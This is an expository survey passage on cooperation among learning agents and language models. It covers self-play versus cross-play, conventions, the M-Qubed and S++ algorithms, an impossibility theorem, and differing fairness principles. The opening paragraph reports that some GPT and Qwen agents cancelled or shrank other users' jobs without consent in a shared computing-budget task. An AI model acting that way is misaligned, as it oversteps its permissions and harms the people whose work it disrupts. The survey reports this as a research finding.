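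In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Adding a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first made teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. The copies could therefore carry out a good plan, but they often failed to choose one when no agent was responsible for doing so. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

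### Training copies to cooperate

Further training can change how copies behave towards each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method from the previous section. Ordinary reinforcement learning drove copies towards greedy play. The main results come from eight training runs with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

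In a negotiation game without messages, two copies divided items that they valued differently. Each could ask for more than it needed, but doing so sent items to the player who valued them less. Copies trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy copies averaged 82.5. In a game where the players could discuss their privately known values before making demands, the Advantage Alignment copies averaged 41.6 and the greedy copies 27.5.

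Copies trained to maximise the sum of both rewards did even better in the second game, at 49.9, but greedy partners easily exploited them. Advantage Alignment is meant to produce a learner that cooperates without being exploitable, which is harder. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, became unstable. Training requires information about the partner's rewards, but the finished model does not need it.

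Training against older copies as well as the current one was important in the negotiation game. Without the older copies, the average fell to 82.7, about the same as for greedy play. Every run that used older copies without the Advantage Alignment term also became greedy.

### Prompts and textbook games

A language model has probably read many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so it may repeat a familiar answer instead of working out what to do. Some prompts make this more likely, such as the one in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, which names the game, states that both players defect in equilibrium and adds that mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal. The paper acknowledges this as a confound. A model's choice could reflect whether it follows the statement about equilibrium or the one about Pareto optimality.

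Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and they suspect that one reason may be that it appears often in training text. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and the public-goods game, even when the games were repeated. Those games are also more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma, which could be another reason models did worse in them.

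Models still cooperate to some extent when the game's name is hidden. *Learning Robust Social Strategies* called the actions A and B and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, yet every model tested initially earned more than it would have by playing greedily. A model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. Sinishaw and colleagues used larger payoff tables, which are less familiar than the standard two-action versions. Scores in them were no worse overall, which is evidence against simple memorisation. Scores were low in their unfamiliar team games, but those games also had more players, so unfamiliarity may not be the cause.

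Assigning a persona in the prompt also affects play, but more in some models than in others. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave four open-weight models 20 personas in a repeated game against GPT-4.1 mini. Trusting and principled personas cooperated most consistently. Phi4 and Ministral 3 cooperated in most sessions at every level of randomness, while the other two, both Gemma models, varied more.

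Familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma cannot by itself explain why some models cooperate more than others. Affonso gave 25 models the same prompt with neutral action labels. The training data for all of them presumably included discussions of the game, yet the highest cooperation rate was 48 times the lowest. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did, which suggests that differences in how companies train their models play a role.

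## Does cooperation in self-play carry over to other partners?

Two copies of an agent can cooperate by following a rule that other agents don't know. Drivers avoid collisions equally well whether they all keep right or all keep left, but someone who has learned one rule is a danger to those who have learned the other. Such a rule is a convention, a pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in one of several possible ways. We can't tell from a self-play score whether the copies share a convention or have a general ability to cooperate, because both bring the same habits to the game.

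### Conventions that only copies share

To test whether cooperation carries over, researchers use cross-play, in which they pair agents trained separately or built on different algorithms. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the results in a matrix whose entry $X_{ij}$ is the joint return when agent $i$ plays agent $j$, so self-play scores lie on the diagonal. Suppose that each training run settles at random on one of five equally good conventions, and that players get 1 if their conventions match and 0 otherwise. Every diagonal entry is then 1, but agents from different runs average only 0.2.

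Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that Hanabi agents that scored well together failed with partners trained separately. Researchers responded with new training methods. Other-Play removes conventions that depend on symmetries in the game, while off-belief learning first trains agents to read past actions only for their literal content. Agents from different training runs now score well together in Hanabi, but *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that such methods often transfer poorly to newer tests or are hard to apply to them.

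Language models can have the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game called Brittle Bridge, in which two players should avoid being on a bridge together. GPT 5.2 wrote a strategy that waits while the other player is crossing and adds a random delay if both start at once. If both still end up on the bridge, the player nearer the start goes back. GPT 5.2 described this as a widely compatible convention, but it was incompatible with Grok 4.1 Fast's strategy. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, released on 30 November, disputes the general conclusion that language models coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners, and notes that the earlier tests used an older generation of models, such as GPT 5.2.

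### Seventeen learners in one tournament

In 2011, Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed with other partners in two kinds of tournament among 17 published learning algorithms, none of which needed to know its partner's payoffs. In the round-robin tournaments, each algorithm played a copy of itself and the 16 others for 300,000 rounds per game, so self-play had little influence on its average payoff.

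The evolutionary tournaments started with equal numbers of agents using each algorithm. Agents met in random pairs, and algorithms that earned more made up a larger share of the next generation. To survive for 1,000 generations, an algorithm had to do well with the other survivors, including copies of itself.

| Game | Highest average payoff | M-Qubed's average payoff and rank | M-Qubed's final population share |
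|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-Qubed, 0.301 | 0.301, 1st | 1.4% |
| Shapley's game | M-Qubed, 0.551 | 0.551, 1st | 100% |
| Matching pennies | M-Qubed, 0.590 | 0.590, 1st | 38.9% |
| Stag hunt | Aspiration learner, 0.679 | 0.620, 3rd | 33.4% |
| Chicken | Aspiration learner, 0.920 | 0.763, 8th | 35.9% |
| Offset game | Fictitious play, 0.447 | 0.163, 9th | 0% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Hyper-Q, 0.941 | 0.800, 10th | 0% |
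| Coordination game | Fictitious play, 0.938 | 0.666, 11th | 0% |
| All twelve games | M-Qubed, 0.616 | 0.616, 1st | 34.2% |

M-Qubed's overall average was significantly higher than every other entrant's, though Sarsa was close behind at 0.600. M-Qubed also had the largest average share of the final population, ahead of the aspiration learner (24.5%) and fictitious play (18.5%). It did well with partners other than its own copies, earning more with 13 of the other 16 algorithms than those algorithms earned in self-play.

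However, winning a tournament does not require much cooperation. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection pays 0.2 and mutual cooperation pays 0.6. M-Qubed won the round robin with an average of 0.301, only a quarter of the way from the defection payoff to the cooperation payoff. The evolutionary tournament favoured cooperation with copies much more strongly. The aspiration learner came third in the round robin with 0.294, but ended the evolutionary tournament with 98.6% of the population.

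CoLF, the Q-learner with a variable learning rate, shows that self-play results can be a poor guide to performance with other partners. In random games with conflicting interests, CoLF did about as well as M-Qubed in self-play, but it averaged 0.805 across all partners, compared with 0.828 for M-Qubed, and its population share stayed near zero. Crandall and Goodrich suggest that CoLF's changing learning rate makes its estimates less accurate, which weakens its responses to other algorithms. They also found that M-Qubed's population share in random common-interest and conflicting-interest games would have been near zero without its optimistic starting estimates, so optimism helped M-Qubed with other learners as well as with copies of itself.

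### Bullying and small losses

M-Qubed did worst in games that reward bullying, which means insisting on one's favourite outcome until the other player gives way. In the coordination game and Battle of the Sexes, the most successful algorithms kept choosing the action with their own highest possible payoff.

In Crandall's 2014 version of Battle of the Sexes, M-Qubed's cautious rule does not protect it against a partner that always insists. If only one player gives way, that player gets 0.67 and the other gets 1. If both insist, each gets 0.33, and if both give way, each gets nothing. M-Qubed's best reply to a partner that always insists is to give way, which earns it 0.67. This is less than the roughly 0.83 each player would average by taking turns, but more than the maximin value of 0.5, so M-Qubed records no loss and the rule does not stop it from giving way.

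M-Qubed would earn only 0.33 per round by holding out against the bully, so it faces the same conflict between security and deterrence that Powers and colleagues described in Chicken.

M-Qubed had a different weakness in random competitive games, where it lost a little in each match to secure learners, such as GIGA and GIGA-WoLF, while it searched for a compromise that didn't exist. It still had the highest round-robin average, 0.532, because its memory let it find and exploit patterns in weaker learners. Its population share also grew at first, but began to fall after about 100 generations and reached zero by about the thousandth, because it met secure learners more often as the weak ones died out.

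M-Qubed's loss tolerance limits these losses, but the tolerance grows with the number of actions. With five actions, it is at least 3,125 points, or about 0.01 per round over a match. Suppose the other algorithms average 0.5, M-Qubed averages 0.49, and population shares grow in proportion to payoffs. M-Qubed's share would then shrink by 2% per generation, and less than a millionth of it would remain after 900 generations. With two actions, losing the minimum tolerance would lower M-Qubed's average payoff by only about 0.0007 per round, and about 30% of its share would remain after 900 generations. M-Qubed did keep a larger share when Crandall and Goodrich limited the random games to two actions.

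They concluded that M-Qubed should have a lower tolerance in competitive games and a high one elsewhere. A learner without access to its partner's payoffs can't determine at the start which setting to use.

### Choosing among whole strategies

Crandall's S++ (2014) chooses among complete strategies, called experts, instead of learning the value of each move. It computes most of the experts from both players' payoffs before the game starts. Leader experts aim for a particular pattern of play and punish a partner that gains by departing from it. Follower experts go along with a partner's plan, play the maximin strategy or learn a best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, S++ has four leaders and eight followers.

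A leader that aims for mutual cooperation keeps a running score of its partner's guilt. A partner that defects once gets 1 instead of 0.6. The leader adds a penalty of 0.1 to the extra 0.4, which makes the guilt 0.5, and then defects until the guilt is gone. When both defect, the partner gets 0.2 per round, which is 0.4 below the target of 0.6, so the punishment lasts two rounds. Over the three rounds, the partner gets 1.4 instead of the 1.8 it could have had by cooperating.

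S++ chooses among its experts as follows:

1. It estimates each expert's potential, the payoff it can expect if the partner responds as the expert intends. A follower of a particular plan has potential only if the partner appears to be leading towards that plan.
2. It sets its aspiration to the highest potential and considers only experts whose potential is at least that high.
3. It follows one of these experts for a few rounds. It then keeps or replaces the expert by a rule similar to the one the basic aspiration learner applies to single actions.
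4. It moves its aspiration towards the payoff it received. As the aspiration falls, less ambitious experts become eligible.

Unlike the basic aspiration learner, S++ also uses its aspiration to rule out unpromising strategies. It therefore tries fewer strategies early on, which makes it easier for its partner to recognise what it is doing. A safety rule like M-Qubed's limits S++'s losses.

In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) compared eight algorithms in self-play in the prisoner's dilemma. Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. By then, fictitious play and a model-based learner had settled on mutual defection, while M-Qubed still averaged a payoff between 0.40 and 0.45, about what random play earns. S++ took longer to cooperate in Chicken, sometimes more than 50 rounds, because each copy tried to bully the other before both learned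 to yield.

S++ needs information about its partner's payoffs, but the information doesn't have to be exact. Crandall added random errors with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.30 to each player's information about the other's payoffs, which ranged from 0 to 1. S++ performed almost as well as it did without the errors, while Bully, Godfather and two versions of Manipulator did substantially worse. Mistaken calculations hurt Manipulator more than S++ because Manipulator commits to one plan and moves through its fallback strategies in order, while S++ keeps comparing many plans.

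### Playing with people

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also paired S++ with 58 people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The participants played four games of at least 50 rounds without knowing who or what their partner was. Pairs of S++ earned more on average than pairs of people. When paired with a person, S++ earned about as much as people did when paired with each other.

In Crandall and colleagues' first study with people, published in 2018, S++ and its human partners reached the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30% of rounds. S++ cooperated with copies of itself, but people did not consistently cooperate with S++ or with each other.

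Crandall and colleagues then gave S++ a way to exchange messages and called the new version S#. Before each round, both players can send non-binding messages from a fixed list. Each of S#'s experts has messages that explain its plan, propose an outcome or respond to a betrayal. S# also favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal.

In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Many participants couldn't tell whether their partner was human, although S# sent more threats and hostile messages, and less praise, than people did.

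Pairs of S# still cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Even without messages, S# pairs did as well as people who could exchange messages. Crandall and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to loyalty and honesty. S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it said it would, while many people broke agreements or stopped cooperating, and almost always did worse as a result. The researchers estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if people had been as loyal and honest as S# but otherwise behaved the same. Much of the gap between self-play and play with people therefore came from the human partners' behaviour, which changes to S# could not fully control.

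### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem, introduced earlier, rules out a universal cooperator, even if it meets only partners with whom early mistakes do no lasting harm. The learner in their proof knows its own payoffs but not its partner's strategy. It gets 1 for matching its partner's choice among $N$ actions and 0 otherwise, and it fails if its long-run average payoff is below what its best fixed action would have earned.

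The proof gives a way to defeat each kind of learner:

- **Learners that eventually settle on one action.** The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it rewards only the action that the learner was least likely to choose. The learner has at most a $1/N$ chance of having chosen it, and otherwise earns only $1/N$ per round when it could have earned 1.
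- **Learners that never stop exploring.** The partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current action and plays at random for longer than that. It would then match the action forever, but the learner has nearly always moved on.
- **Learners that might do either.** Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the learner never settles against a random partner. With three actions, the method for learners that settle costs it almost ⅓ − γ per round, and the method for explorers costs it at least about γ/3. The partner can choose whichever does more damage. Even at γ = ¼, where these two bounds are equal, the learner loses about 1/12 per round.

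This partner is far from typical. It has to know the learner's full algorithm, and Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge that there may be no computer program that can carry out its strategy against a learner that might do either. They leave open whether some program could cooperate with every partner that a computer can run. The theorem also doesn't account for the partner's payoffs. If the partner wants to match too, its random play hurts both players.

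Existing algorithms are guaranteed to match the best fixed action against a partner if, whatever happened before, each action's average payoff over a fixed trial period is a good guide to its long-run value. The trial period can also grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. Fictitious play does not meet this condition because it becomes slower to change its reply as the game goes on.

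Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest restricting why partners adapt rather than how much they remember. For example, one could assume that a partner uses a complicated strategy only if it expects to earn more than with a simpler one. They did not prove that this assumption is enough.

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) proposes a class of partners called socially intelligent agents, which have low regret individually and reach Pareto-efficient outcomes with one another. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) shows that a newcomer can learn to cooperate with such a population by watching its members play each other. This takes far fewer observations than pure imitation, for which the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the game.

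An outsider can therefore benefit from observing self-play among the members. However, the 2024 paper compares the members' success with an equilibrium of the one-round game, so its result doesn't cover mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperators with different ideas of fairness

Two agents may both want a deal and still disagree about which deal is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players choose between concerts of Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the highest total, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most. Tossing a coin to choose each concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the best outcome by the Nash criterion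 if they get 0 when they fail to agree. All three choices are efficient, and each follows a reasonable principle.

The researchers compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents, which anticipate their partner's learning, cooperated whether or not they had trained together. In the concert game, agents trained together usually reached an efficient outcome, but different training runs led to different ones, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Chance during training was enough to give them incompatible habits, even though nobody had given them conflicting principles.

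Other agents had an explicit principle, which was to maximise some measure of the players' joint welfare. Each learned a cooperative strategy that did this and a second strategy that punished partners for departing from it. Stastny and colleagues tested these agents in a version of the Coin Game where the players get the highest total by collecting shared coins together, which benefits one player more than the other. Under a principle that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a coin for itself.

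A score of 0 meant failure to cooperate, and 1 meant the best result by at least one of the two principles. Pairs scored 0.82 when both agents maximised the total and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. When the agents had different principles, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which principle. This is probably because the players clash only when each player's principle favours that player. If each principle favours the other player, neither asks for more than its partner will give.

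Some of the damage came from misplaced punishment. The agents sometimes treated a move that followed a different fair principle as a defection.

Stastny and colleagues prove that such mistakes can lead to permanent mutual punishment. The concert game shows how:

1. The first player expects both to choose Bach, and the second expects both to choose Stravinsky. Their choices differ, so each sees the other break the deal.
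2. Each switches to the action that limits the other's best possible payoff. For the first player this is Bach, which leaves the second at most 1. For the second it is Stravinsky, which leaves the first at most 2.
3. They therefore keep making the choices that caused the dispute, and both get 0 forever.

The first player could have guaranteed itself an average of 4/3, and the second an average of 2/3, by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Each threat would support cooperation between two agents that agreed on the deal, but here the threats leave both players worse off than if they had protected themselves this way.

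As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of acceptable principles. Before punishing its partner, an agent checks whether the partner is following another principle on the list. If so, the agent chooses again from the list at random. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one player flexible in this way raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible raised it to 0.91.

A partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only the principle it likes best, since the flexible agent will eventually adopt it. Agents that refuse to be exploited in this way can do badly together if their strategies come from different equilibria. In the concert game, suppose the first player's strategy comes from an equilibrium that gives it 4 and the second player 1, while the second player's strategy comes from an equilibrium that gives each of them 2. The first player can't get more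 than 2, because otherwise it could gain by deviating from the equal equilibrium. Likewise, the second can't get more than 1, because otherwise it could gain by deviating from the unequal one. Together they get at most 3, whereas the equal equilibrium would give them a total of 4 and the unequal one a total of 5.

In these experiments, each agent knows the other's rewards, and the flexible agents choose from a short list their designers wrote. Real negotiators may also disagree about the facts or misreport what they want.

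### Language models paired with other models

Recent cross-play tests of language models show that cooperation among copies can disappear when the partner is a different model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* paired four models in every combination across four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, nearly always defected. When the models answered without reasoning first, each larger model always cooperated with its copies and with the other large models, but every pair that included the small model ended in mutual defection. Both patterns were weaker when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

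The larger models were protecting themselves, but their perfect self-play scores did not predict how little they would earn with the small model. In Battle of the Sexes, pairs that included the small model also failed to take turns.

Affonso found a similar pattern among 16 models. Most cooperated with other models about as often as with copies of themselves, or less often. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models did at least as well as the best of 240 fixed classical strategies, such as tit-for-tat, but adapted less well than people when conditions changed. Unlike another model, a fixed strategy doesn't revise its plan in response to what it learns, so success against one is weak evidence of whether two learners can settle on a deal.

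### When self-play matters in its own right

A user whose agent will mostly meet copies of itself has good reason to put self-play first, even if the copies rely on a convention that only they share. Suppose one learner earns 0.6 with copies and 0.2 with everyone else, while a more adaptable one earns 0.5 and 0.4. If copies make up a share $s$ of its partners, the first learner averages $0.2 + 0.4s$ and the second $0.4 + 0.1s$. The first learner does better only if copies make up more than two-thirds of its partners.

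Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that an algorithm must do well in self-play to survive in an evolving population. The aspiration learner supports this claim, since it took over almost the entire population in the prisoner's dilemma. But an algorithm has to spread before it can benefit from playing against copies of itself. In Crandall and Goodrich's evolutionary tournaments, each algorithm started with about 6% of the population. At that share, the specialist in the example averages 0.22 and the adaptable learner 0.41, so early users would have little reason to choose the specialist.

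Agents trained separately with the same algorithm may not behave like the copies in a self-play test. Stastny and colleagues' separately trained LOLA agents, for example, failed to coordinate. Users who train their own agents therefore need cross-play scores between training runs. Self-play is a better guide for people who all use the same finished language model, because every copy has the same weights. Different instructions can still lead the copies to seek different deals.
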